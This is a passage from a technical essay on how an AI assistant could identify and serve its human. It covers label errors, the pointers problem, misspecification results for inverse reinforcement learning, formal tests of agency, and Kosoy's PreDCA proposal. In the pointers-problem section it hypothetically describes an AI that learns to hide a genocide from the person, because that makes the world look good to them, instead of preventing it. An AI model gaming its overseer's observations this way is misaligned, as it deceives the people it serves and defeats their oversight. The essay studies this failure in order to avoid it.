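If the labellers make mistakes, the wrong concept has an advantage. Suppose they mislabel 1% of 10,000 recordings, perhaps by confusing Ana with her sister. The concept "Ana" matches 9,900 labels, and "whatever the labellers marked as Ana" matches all 10,000. A learner that allows for a 1% error rate needs about 808 extra bits to account for the mistakes if it uses the right concept, and none if it uses the wrong one. It will therefore prefer the right concept only if it is simpler by at least that much. 808 bits is only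 about 100 characters of program text, but a system that already has a detailed model of its own training may need very few bits to refer to the labels.

Demski tentatively suggests that people should also label made-up examples, including some set in imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything. A bridge in such a world is still a bridge even though nobody there has labelled it, so the example distinguishes being a bridge from being labelled one. This works only if the system judges the imaginary world by what is in it and ignores the label that people in the real world have just given the example. People also have to understand the examples, so the system must be able to explain its model of the world to them, which Demski regards as a large separate problem. Premise 4 holds for ordinary labels, and this remedy is still a sketch.

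### The human's own concepts

Even a robot that has correctly identified Ana faces a similar difficulty with her wishes, because they refer to things as she understands them. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines an AI that asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures of them. In one world, there is a genocide in a distant country. The person would much rather there weren't, but few of the pictures show any sign of it, so this world ranks about the same as a peaceful one. In another, the genocide is on the news, so the person sees pictures of mass graves and ranks that world low.

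The AI concludes that the person objects to seeing mass graves on the news, so it will hide a genocide if that is easier than preventing one. It has learned which worlds *look* good to the person without learning that the person cares whether people are being killed. More rankings of the same kind won't help, because they all depend on what the person notices.

In a person's model of the world, Wentworth calls the things that the person infers rather than directly observes *latent variables*. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, these variables correspond to. Some correspond to nothing. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, and it is unclear what an AI should do about that if there are no ghosts.

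Wentworth doesn't think all concepts are like this. Trees form a pattern that occurs in many places, so you can learn something about one tree by examining another. Even an alien could notice the pattern and use it to make predictions. This suggests that a robot and a person could come to share the concept of a tree, and perhaps of a person, without anyone defining it.

### When the model is slightly wrong

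In practice, designers fix the planner by assuming a particular *behavioural model*, such as noisy rationality, and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model still lead to a usable reward function. If the robot assumes perfect rationality, any error can make the reward function unusable. If it assumes noisy rationality and only β is wrong, it still ranks all policies in the correct order. If the person's behaviour differs from noisy rationality in other ways but they still choose the best actions most often, the robot can at least identify the best policies.

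The robot loses these guarantees if it is wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate expected very small errors of this kind to have small effects. In their next paper, they found that nothing guarantees this.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1, called the STARC distance. A distance of 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. Roughly speaking, a behavioural model is *ε-robust* to a mistake if the inferred reward function is never further than ε from the true one. The last term needed is *S′-redistribution*, which means changing the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Such changes shouldn't affect how a sensible person behaves.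 Their Theorem 5 can then be stated as follows:

**Theorem 5.** Let f_τ be a behavioural model whose policies stay the same under S′-redistribution with the transition function τ. If τ₁ and τ₂ are different transition functions, then f_τ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_τ₂ for any ε below 0.5, whichever transition function and discount factor define the STARC distance.

Here τ₁ is how the robot assumes the person's world works, and τ₂ is how it really works. The theorem applies however close the two are, and it covers both perfect and noisy rationality. Skalse and Abate regard a distance of 0.5 as very large.

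The kitchen from the first section shows how this can happen. The robot assumes that a slice of bread lands on the floor one time in twenty. Suppose that Ana doesn't care about bread at all, and prepares some half the time for no particular reason. Now take a strange reward function that gives 100 for a slice on the counter and −1,900 for a slice on the floor. The robot calculates an expected reward of

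0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,900 = 0

and concludes that the strange function explains Ana's indifference as well as the true one does. If slices really land on the floor 6% of the time, the expected reward is

0.94 × 100 − 0.06 × 1,900 = −20

A robot that had adopted the strange function and then learned the true rate would start keeping Ana away from bread.

A robot would need a peculiar prior to adopt such a function. The theorem shows only that behaviour doesn't rule the function out. Skalse and Abate say that designers might avoid the problem by allowing only certain reward functions, as long as the true one is among them.

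Errors about how the person behaves can do similar damage. Suppose a noisily rational person with β = 1 values tea at 0.01 more than coffee. This person picks tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the preference that the robot infers. Skalse and Abate prove more generally, in their Theorem 3, that very different reward functions can produce arbitrarily similar policies.

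These results also apply to a robot that has found the human but drawn the boundary in slightly the wrong place. Moving the boundary from Ana's message to her fingertip moves her phone into the environment, so an error about the boundary is partly an error about the transition function.

How much this matters depends on what the robot does with the reward function. Rane and colleagues cite an upper limit on the loss for one standard version of IRL when the robot carries out the same task that it watched:

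loss ≤ γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² × D

where |R|max is the largest possible reward and D measures the largest difference between the assumed and the true transition probabilities. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, an error of 5% versus 6% gives D = 0.02 and a loss of at most 1.8, when the best possible total is 10. With a tenth of the error, the loss is at most 0.18. A robot that reproduces what people already do can therefore afford small errors. The guarantee disappears when the robot uses the inferred reward function to choose between new ways of doing things, which is the main reason for inferring one.

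Premise 5 is therefore correct that small errors aren't guaranteed to be harmless, but it doesn't show that they usually do harm. The Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues helped real people even though its model of them was far from perfect.

### Is "human" a natural category?

The optimistic reply to the sceptic came up in an online discussion about training AI systems to cooperate with people. One participant suggested that the best strategy might be not to learn about humans at all, because a sufficiently powerful system could adapt to any partner it met while making only a limited number of mistakes. The participant worried that this would make it even harder for CIRL to distinguish humans from the environment.

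Rohin Shah, one of the researchers who compared assistance with reward learning, doubted that the strategy would work well. Suppose you and a partner each have to say "heads" or "tails", and you win if you say the same word. You can probably manage this with a human partner, but you can't with an arbitrary agent, because you know nothing about how it chooses. The more kinds of partner a system has to be prepared for, the worse it can coordinate with any one of them. Shah also remarked that a system that adapts to a human is learning about humans.

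The other participant answered that the system would be learning about humans in a less useful way. A system trained on many records of human behaviour has to form a broad model of people, which its designers can find and use. A system that only adapts to its surroundings has no need to separate people from the complicated things around them. It might count a person's phone and car as part of the person, and so model humans as having built-in wifi and wheels that carry them at 150 km/h. Such a system could still work well with someone who has a phone and a car, but you wouldn't want to rely on its model of what humans value.

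Shah largely agreed with this and thought that systems would eventually just play well with their environment. But he argued that by then they would have a good concept of "human", because humans are a natural category. He expected others to dispute this and didn't defend it there.

One can defend it with the reasoning Wentworth applies to trees. A robot that treats Ana and her car as a single thing predicts well while she is driving, but badly when she lends the car to her brother or takes the train. A robot that treats them as separate things predicts well in all three cases, and can use much of what it knows about Ana to predict her brother. The concept of a person thus improves the robot's predictions, whether or not anyone rewards the robot for having it.

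This defence depends on varied experience. If Ana never lends her car and never takes the train, the robot has little reason to distinguish her from the car. The other participant's worry is therefore reasonable for a system that learns only in one house, but much less so for one that has already learned from millions of books and videos.

### Do AI systems share human concepts?

Results from recent experiments are mixed. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 language models a test psychologists had designed for people. The models listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into kinds, such as sensory experiences, emotions and other inner states, social matters and mere word associations, and checked whether people and models gave the same kinds of answers for the same words.

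Agreement was measured by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. Two groups of people would agree at an estimated 0.97. No model scored above about 0.38 with people, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored between 0.26 and 0.30. The models produced too many word associations and too few emotions and inner states. Larger models were not reliably better, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people. A second test with different words had similar results.

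The same models did much better when the researchers asked them directly to rate words on such dimensions. The best one came within about 0.1 of the human level, and larger models did better on this task. The researchers also looked inside two smaller models and found features corresponding to some of the dimensions. When they strengthened such a feature, the model mentioned more properties of that kind. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it the way people do.

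Other research has found a similar gap between giving the right answers and organising concepts as people do. *Representational similarity* measures whether two systems treat the same items as alike. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models agreed fairly well with people's judgements of individual sentences, but clearly less well on this measure. For sarcastic sentences, the correlation between one Llama model and people was almost zero.

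The way a language model was built and trained matters a lot for how closely its concepts of everyday objects match people's. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), a statistical model based on these choices explained 78% of the variation in that match. Training on images as well as text didn't seem to help, and may have hurt. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) reports that language models also match human brain activity, in regions that represent a concept whichever form it comes in.

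None of these experiments tests the concept of a human being, which is probably easier than justice or sarcasm because one can see and point at people. Existing software can follow a body through a video once someone draws a box around it. The weaker results for abstract concepts matter more for the reward parameter θ, since people want things like fairness, privacy and a pleasant evening. On this evidence, a robot is more likely to misunderstand what Ana means by these words than to mistake the cat for a person.

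### What the concept leaves undone

Even if Shah is right and Ana's robot has an excellent concept of a human, it still has to know which human to serve. The concept makes this much easier to specify, because about 33 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among eight billion, and two are enough in a household of four. Without the concept, the designer would first have to define what a person is. But the robot can't get even those two answers just by watching the household, so someone has to provide them.

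The robot's objective also has to use its concept of the human. As in Wentworth's example of the cat on the keyboard, a robot can know exactly who Ana is and still have an objective that refers to whatever types at her keyboard.

Even if the objective does refer to Ana, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem still applies in full, because they assumed that the observer knew who the human was. A robot can reliably recognise Ana and predict every cup of coffee she will drink without knowing whether she would have preferred tea.

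## Formal tests for finding agents in an environment

Someone has to tell Ana's robot to serve Ana, but the instruction would be shorter if the robot could already distinguish the agents in her house, which pursue goals, from mere mechanisms. It might then work out by itself that a draught or a script has no wishes. Researchers, many of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, have proposed formal definitions of an agent. One is based on how well a goal predicts a thing's behaviour, and another on whether the behaviour changes when its consequences change.

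### Which description predicts better?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people predict what things do in two main ways, either by using physics or by assuming that the thing has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Physics works better for a falling stone because it gives the path the stone will take, while a desire to reach the ground would fit many paths. Assuming desires works better for AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that picks moves in the board game go. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a lot.

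To turn this into a calculation, Orseau and colleagues define a *device* as a rule that goes straight from inputs to outputs. They describe an agent by the goal it pursues, and allow it to make mistakes. An observer starts with a list of possible devices and a list of possible goals, each with a weight. M_d is the weighted average of the probabilities that the devices give to the observed behaviour, and M_g is the same average for the goals. If "agent" and "device" are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

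P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 such situations, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible rules. An agent takes a shortest route to one of the balloons but makes mistakes at an unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand.

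Suppose that a triangle already moving right takes ten more steps to the right across open floor and reaches the red balloon. Averaged over all the rules a device might follow, the probability of these ten moves is 1/286. For an agent that wants the red balloon, if right was the only best move each time, the average over all error rates is 1/11. Red is one of four possible goals, and the other three add almost nothing if they lie in other directions, so M_g is about 1/44. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore

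(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 87%

It isn't higher because "keep going" is also a good description of a straight walk. The experiments used longer and more varied paths:

| What the triangle does | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Follows the walls, turning when one is in front | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
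| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The triangle's clumsy trip to the blue balloon is strong evidence of a goal because the balloon is hard to reach, and few devices would get there. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. A device explained this far better than an agent with a single goal, but an agent that occasionally switches goals explained it better still. Whether the observer classifies the triangle as an agent therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer has considered.

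The method also assumes "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs. The robot can use it to test whether Ana's hands behave like an agent, but not to determine whether her hands are a sensible system to test.

It works less well on the script that always presses button 1. If the candidates are a device that has nothing to react to and an agent that wants either outcome 1 or outcome 2, then 20 presses of button 1 have an average probability of 1/21 for the device and 1/21 for either goal, since an agent that wants outcome 2 might be one that always errs. The probability of an agent is therefore exactly 50%, as it would be after any other sequence of presses. The robot in the earlier example could detect the script only because it already knew how often people slip.

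### Changing the consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make a similar criticism. They point out that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, a goal can't describe any of them more briefly than a plain list does. They also object that *Agents and Devices* considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is optimal for blocking the water, but only by accident, because the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

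"Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. For example, a profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse's chances of getting it are

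- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

An experimenter could put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75% of the time. Either change alone swaps the two numbers, and a mouse that has had time to learn of the change will start going left.

Formally, each quantity gets two variables. One is its value on a single run, such as which way the mouse went. The other is its *mechanism*, the rule that produces those values run after run. The mouse's mechanism is its policy. The experimenter intervenes on mechanisms, and keeps each change in place long enough for an agent to adapt. The procedure then goes as follows:

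1. Hold everything fixed except two variables. Change one, and draw an arrow to the other if it responds. Repeat this for every pair.
2. Take each arrow from one mechanism to another, for example from the cheese to the mouse's policy. Check that the policy still responds when getting the cheese has no further effects. If it does, the mouse cares about the cheese for its own sake.
3. Check that the policy stops responding when the mouse's moves have no effects. If it does, the mouse was responding because of what its moves achieve.
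4. Where an arrow passes both checks, label its source a goal and its target a decision. Decisions and goals connected by such arrows belong to the same agent.

The arrow from the ice to the policy fails the check in step 2 because the mouse stops adjusting to the ice once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The ice therefore matters to the mouse only as a means of getting the cheese.

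Kenton and colleagues prove that this method finds the right decisions, goals and agents under five assumptions. The assumptions are demanding. For example, agents must always respond optimally, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Such control is feasible in a software simulation but much less so in Ana's kitchen.

Even a crude version of the experiment would help the robot tell a human from a script, though. After 20 presses of button 1, the robot that had considered a script gave it a probability of 65%. Suppose someone swaps the wires, so that button 1 produces outcome 2, and tells whoever is pressing. A human who wants outcome 1 would then press button 1 only by mistake, 10% of the time. One more press of button 1 would raise the probability of a script to about 95%, and one press of button 2 would rule a script out. The robot needed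 dozens more presses to reach 95% by watching alone.

The human has to know about the swap, because someone who doesn't will keep pressing button 1 and look just like the script. The robot also has to change the wiring or wait until somebody else does, and a robot that only watches an action channel can't change it itself.

### Who chooses the variables?

The modeller has to supply the list of variables that the procedure works on. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that matter to the question and that the modeller knows how to measure and change. The choice alters the answer in their example, where a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not.

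| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three models are reasonable, because somebody did decide on a blueprint to get a thermometer that reads correctly. But in the second, the thermometer itself gets the label "decision", because the designer isn't in the model. A robot whose model contains Ana's keyboard but not Ana could make the same mistake and treat the keystrokes as where the deciding happens.

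Kenton and colleagues also tried their procedure on an assistance game, but the procedure failed. They think it draws the arrows correctly, but its last step assigns decisions to the same agent if they serve the same goal. The human and the robot share one reward function, so the procedure merges them into a single agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this, perhaps by using what each player remembers.

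### A thermostat, a chess program, a company and a sleeper

Orseau and colleagues treat a thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it's cold, switch on the heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if the heater cooled the room instead. An existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so they don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known what the heater would do, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

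A chess program built like AlphaGo's policy network is an agent by the first definition, since the description "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. It isn't an agent by the second, because a trained network with fixed weights would keep trying to checkmate even if the players agreed that checkmate now loses the game. Training under the new rule would have produced a different network, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent. A program that plans ahead from a written list of rules is harder to classify, because it would adapt if someone edited the list, and one could regard the edit as informing the program.

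A company passes the second test if it changes its prices when the market changes. It probably passes the first as well, because assuming that it seeks profit predicts its prices more simply than modelling every employee would. But no employee has to be pursuing the company's goal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) explain this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* with *actor-critic* learning, a common design for AI systems. The actor chooses whatever action the critic rates highest, and the critic is trained only to make its ratings accurate. Neither aims at a high reward, but together they behave like one agent that does. Jørgensen and colleagues count such a group as a collective agent if a simpler model with one agent makes the same predictions as the detailed model, including under interventions. A designer could use this to check whether a couple can be modelled as the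 single human in CIRL, or whether the robot has to represent two people who sometimes want different things.

Both definitions are hard to apply to a sleeping person. During the night, "lies still and sometimes turns over" predicts Ana's behaviour better than any goal, so an observer would class her as a device if it saw only the night, but not if it had watched her all week. She also doesn't adapt to changed consequences while she is asleep. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because they usually adapt when someone suitably informs them, which in this case means waking her up. A robot that reran either test every minute might conclude, while everyone in the house was asleep, that none of them was an agent. It should instead treat Ana's being an agent as lasting, just as CIRL treats her reward parameter θ as fixed whether or not she is doing anything.

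### Does agency depend on the observer?

The two definitions disagree about the chess program, and each gives different answers about the thermostat or the sleeper depending on what the observer includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common account in which an agent has four properties, and argue that an observer has to make a prior choice to judge each one:

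- *A boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a person's stick can count as part of the person or not, depending on what the person is doing with it.
- *Being the source of its own actions.* A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of the fall, but a causal model shows this only if it includes the right variables. Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues here, who say themselves that their results are relative to a choice of variables.
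- *A goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock the goal of rolling downhill.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a *reference frame* and conclude that something is an agent only relative to a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and a proof for later work.

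They seem right that some choice is always necessary, and the choice of boundary matters most for CIRL, since the same question arises for Ana's phone as for Bohr's stick. Their claim that the choices are arbitrary is less convincing, because some frames predict much better than others, and they mention predictive power themselves as a possible way to choose. Jørgensen and colleagues agree that anything can count as an agent if its goal may be trivial, so they call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the broken thermostat, which does the same thing in every setting.

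Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. That doesn't quite follow. A passenger's speed relative to the train differs from their speed relative to the ground, but everyone who measures it in the same frame gets the same number.

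Kagan and colleagues prefer to look at how a system works inside, since outward behaviour can mislead. They sort systems into three classes. Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory. Class II systems have memory but process information by fixed rules. In Class III systems, the rules themselves change as a result of the system's own activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. This classification works for Ana when she is asleep, because a system's class depends on the most complex processing it contains, and her brain doesn't lose that overnight. But a system's class still depends partly on how it is described. Kagan and colleagues put the classic on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, although "bang-bang" is just another name for a controller that switches fully on or off. A household robot also can't look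 inside its residents to see how they process information.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score. The score is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does, after adjusting the assumed level of competence to fit. In the paper's example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right. Random guessing predicts its next move with an average log-probability of ln 0.5 = −0.69. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on wanting cheese averages −0.50, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

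Unlike Kenton and colleagues' procedure, this score doesn't require anyone to label variables as mechanisms by hand, and it can register partial competence. However, it doesn't distinguish pursuing something from avoiding it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

The score can also rank the script above the human. With fixed wiring, a script that always presses button 1 scores 0.69 for the goal of outcome 1, while a human who wants outcome 1 and slips one time in ten scores only 0.37. If the wiring were visible and changed at random from day to day, the human would still score 0.37, but the script would drop to 0 because it would get outcome 1 only half the time. As with the swapped wires, the script is revealed by its failure to respond to a change that should affect how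 an agent pursues the goal.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) tests whether the changes in a system's internal state are consistent with an agent that holds beliefs about a hidden situation, updates them correctly and acts optimally on them. This test doesn't compare predictions. It is precise in principle, but it needs a full description of the system's internal workings, which is available for a small program but not for Ana.

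### From an agent to Ana

Even if these tests worked perfectly in Ana's house, the robot would still have a long list of candidates. Ana's brother adapts when his actions have different effects. So does the cat, as the mouse example suggests, and so might the robot itself. Ana's phone could add another candidate, because the company that supplies its ready-made replies can retrain the software when people stop tapping them. By the definition of Kenton and colleagues, an agent other than Ana is therefore behind the suggestion "Sounds great!"

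The robot would therefore need a concept of a human to remove the cat, the company and itself from the list. Ana and her brother would remain, and neither test distinguishes between them, so someone would still have to tell the robot which of them to serve.

### Can you help something that isn't an agent?

In an online discussion with Rohin Shah about assistance games, AI safety researcher Alex Flint questioned whether a robot should look for agents in the first place. He gave the example of a rainforest, which is hard to see as pursuing one set of objectives because its plants and animals spend much of their energy competing. But people can obviously harm it, by clearing the trees, or protect it. Flint added that "agent" is only an approximate description of humans too.

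Shah wasn't persuaded by the rainforest example, because he thought that helping something only makes sense if you can see it as pursuing a goal. If "help the rainforest" means anything to him, it is because he can ask what the forest is "trying to do". The phrase could also mean doing what environmentalists want, but then the goals are human ones. He expected every model of humans to be wrong somewhere, and wanted to hear exactly how a robot would misbehave as a result. He did concede that CIRL is seriously flawed in assuming a fixed reward function, since people's preferences change.

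Flint replied that designers use the idea of an agent twice, in their own thinking about the AI system and inside the system as its model of a human. They can revise their own thinking whenever they like, but the system can revise its model only if they build it to do so. He added that one can give a country economic advice or military assistance without simply helping each of its citizens, and that one can help a tree by watering it, cleaning parasites off its bark and cutting away dead branches.

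Shah thought that helping still depends on a goal in these cases. Trees take in water and produce fruit and seeds in a way that wouldn't happen by chance, so helping a tree means helping it do more of that. A country's goals are too complicated to work out, but money and power are useful for almost any goal, so giving a country either one usually helps it.

Flint and Shah moved closer to agreement through Flint's idea of an *optimising system*, a part of the world that moves predictably towards a small set of outcomes, whether or not it contains anything like an agent. Shah suggested that helping something makes sense if it is an optimising system, and that researchers could probably extend assistance games from agents to such systems. Flint found this encouraging, but still suspected that one could help some living things without any concept of an agent, though he said he didn't know how.

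Another participant worried that helping a human might be nearly as puzzling as helping a rainforest. Shah answered that it shouldn't be too hard to do some good for something roughly like an agent without causing massive harm. He thought the difficulty was in making an AI system want to help, not in making it competent enough to do so.

Shah's revised criterion is useful for deciding what a robot can help, since it covers trees and plausibly a sleeping Ana, but it is less useful for deciding whose behaviour counts as evidence. Kenton and colleagues point out that Flint's definition leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which its environment. For example, the temperature in a house with Ana, a thermostat and a heater moves predictably towards 20°, but a CIRL robot still has to know that Ana is the only one of the three who can change her mind.

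## Identifying the user by causal history

A test for agency leaves Ana's robot with several candidates. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), which would narrow such a list to the agents that could have stopped the AI from existing. Ana, for example, could have left the robot in its box.

As in the assistance POMDP, the AI plans alone and the human is part of its environment. But the designer doesn't tell the AI which part that is, and there is no action channel. The AI has to find its user the same way it learns everything else about the world.

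Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, lists some questions this approach is meant to settle. A person's inputs and outputs could be light on the retina and muscle contractions, or they could be voltages at the surface of the brain. It also isn't clear whether an inner monologue counts. Even if the designers choose the muscles and wire them to sensors, the AI's goal might refer to the sensors instead of the muscles. Kosoy answers by treating a person as a program that the universe is running.

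### Which programs is the world running?

PreDCA relies on a theory called *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Infra-Bayesianism is a way of handling uncertainty. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that it is for analysing learning when you can't assume that the real environment is among the learner's hypotheses. It uses sets of probabilities instead of single ones. For example, a hypothesis might give the chance of rain only as a range, from 20% to 60%, and the agent then plans for the worst case in that range.

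In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a hypothesis covers both the physical state of the world and the output of every program, including how the two are connected. An operation called the *bridge transform* uses this hypothesis to determine which programs the world is running. Roughly, a program is running if the world would look different had the program's output been different.

Suppose the heating in Ana's house switches on whenever a small program outputs "too cold". If that program had given the opposite output, the heater would be off and the room would be colder, so the house is running the program. A program that counts the prime numbers below a trillion could output anything without changing the house, so the house isn't running it. Kosoy has said that the sets of probabilities are essential, because with ordinary probabilities the bridge transform would count almost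 every program as always running.

On this view, Ana's mind is a program too, one that takes in what she sees and hears and outputs what she does. The program also determines what she would do in situations she has never been in, so an AI that identified it would know much more than a record of her actions could contain.

These hypotheses describe the world from the outside, with the AI somewhere in it. Most theories of ideal agents instead describe the world as a relation between the agent's actions and its observations. Kosoy and Appel point out that, for such an agent, "all the camera's pixels go black" is a very simple event, so a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change at that moment is hardly more complicated than one in which they don't. The agent could therefore seriously consider whether covering its camera would change the laws of physics.

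### How strongly a program counts as an agent

The heating program and Ana are both programs, so the AI needs a way to tell which of them have goals. Kosoy's measure of intelligence compares what a program does with what random behaviour would achieve. Written with a utility function U, which assigns a number to how well things go, it is

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

Here G is the program, G* is the policy it follows, and π is a policy drawn at random. The probability is the share of random policies that do at least as well as G*. If one in 1,024 does, g is 10 bits.

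On its own, g is too generous, because any behaviour looks brilliant if the goal is to behave in exactly that way. A table is extremely good at being that very table. Kosoy therefore subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the utility function. The agency of G with goal U is g(G | U) − K(U), and *Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent*, by a group of trainee researchers, gives the matching formula for how likely each goal is:

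P(U) ∝ 2^(g(G | U) − K(U))

Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, illustrates the penalty with a woman who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket, in that order. She might want red things, or she might want exactly this sequence. Suppose that the basket holds 16 items, of which only these four are red, and that it takes 6 bits to specify "red things". There are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 = 43,680 ways to take four items in order, so it takes 15.4 bits to specify one sequence.

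| Goal | Sequences that do at least as well | g | K | g − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | 24 | 10.8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| This exact sequence | 1 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 0 |

The second goal fits better, but the complexity of its description cancels the entire gain in fit. The formula favours "red things" by a factor of 2^4.8, or about 28 to 1.

Kosoy presents this as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, who argued that behaviour is compatible with any reward function. It does rule out the explanation they found hardest to exclude, in which Ana hates coffee and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. Every policy avoids coffee at least as well as hers does, so g is zero. But the measure relies on the assumption that agents tend to succeed at what they want, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary.

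The assumption also doesn't help with Ana's habits. She would be better off with tea in the evening, but drinks coffee twice a day. If she can choose coffee, tea or water each time, there are nine possible policies. No other policy does as well as hers at getting coffee both times, so g is 3.2 for that goal. For her true goal, coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, five of the nine do at least as well as hers, so g is only 0.8. The formula gives the wrong goal a higher score even before the penalty for complexity, and the AI would go on serving the coffee that keeps her awake.

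An AI that knew Ana's whole program might do better. Kosoy suspects that a mature version of the theory would count some of a person's inner life as part of what the person does, so Ana's private regrets could also be evidence. Kosoy expects some ambiguity to remain for any imperfect agent, and thinks the AI could resolve it arbitrarily or cautiously.

The result also depends on how one draws the random policies. One commenter noticed that if all sequences of actions are equally likely, the penalty stops working for a long enough life. Suppose describing Ana's brain takes a billion bits, and she makes two billion yes-or-no choices. The goal "do exactly what this brain would do" then has a g of two billion and a K of about one billion, so it scores about a billion bits. A sensible goal might score less, because many slightly different lives would serve it equally well. *The Learning-Theoretic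 Agenda* includes variants of the measure in which simple policies are more likely to be drawn. Ana's own policy then has a probability of at least about 1 in 2^(1 billion), so g can't be much more than a billion, and the contrived goal scores about zero.

### A programmer, a cat and a distant civilisation

Suppose Ana has programmed an AI and switches it on at noon. The first stage, detection, identifies the AI's *precursors*. Under a given hypothesis about the world, an agent H is a precursor if H could have followed some policy that would have kept the AI's program from ever running.

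Ana is a precursor because she could have left the switch alone. Soto points out that many other agents also qualify. Ana's cat could have gnawed through the power cable, and a distant civilisation could have invaded Earth long ago. Her brother, who lives in another town, could have talked her out of the project.

The second stage, classification, sorts the precursors. In Kosoy's first outline, the AI discards a hypothesis if any precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, because such a precursor is probably someone simulating the AI to deceive it. Taken literally, this rule would make the AI discard a true hypothesis if the distant civilisation exists. Kosoy's more detailed version has three classes. Humans are "benign", non-human agents in the AI's real past are "irrelevant", and most simulation hypotheses should contain at least one "malign" precursor. The AI would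 sort precursors by their intelligence, their computing power, how well they fit a rough model of the human brain, and what people know about other AIs.

That still leaves every human who could have prevented the AI, possibly including people who died long ago. Kosoy originally planned to combine all their utility functions. She then suggested a way to pick out the user as the nearest precursor.

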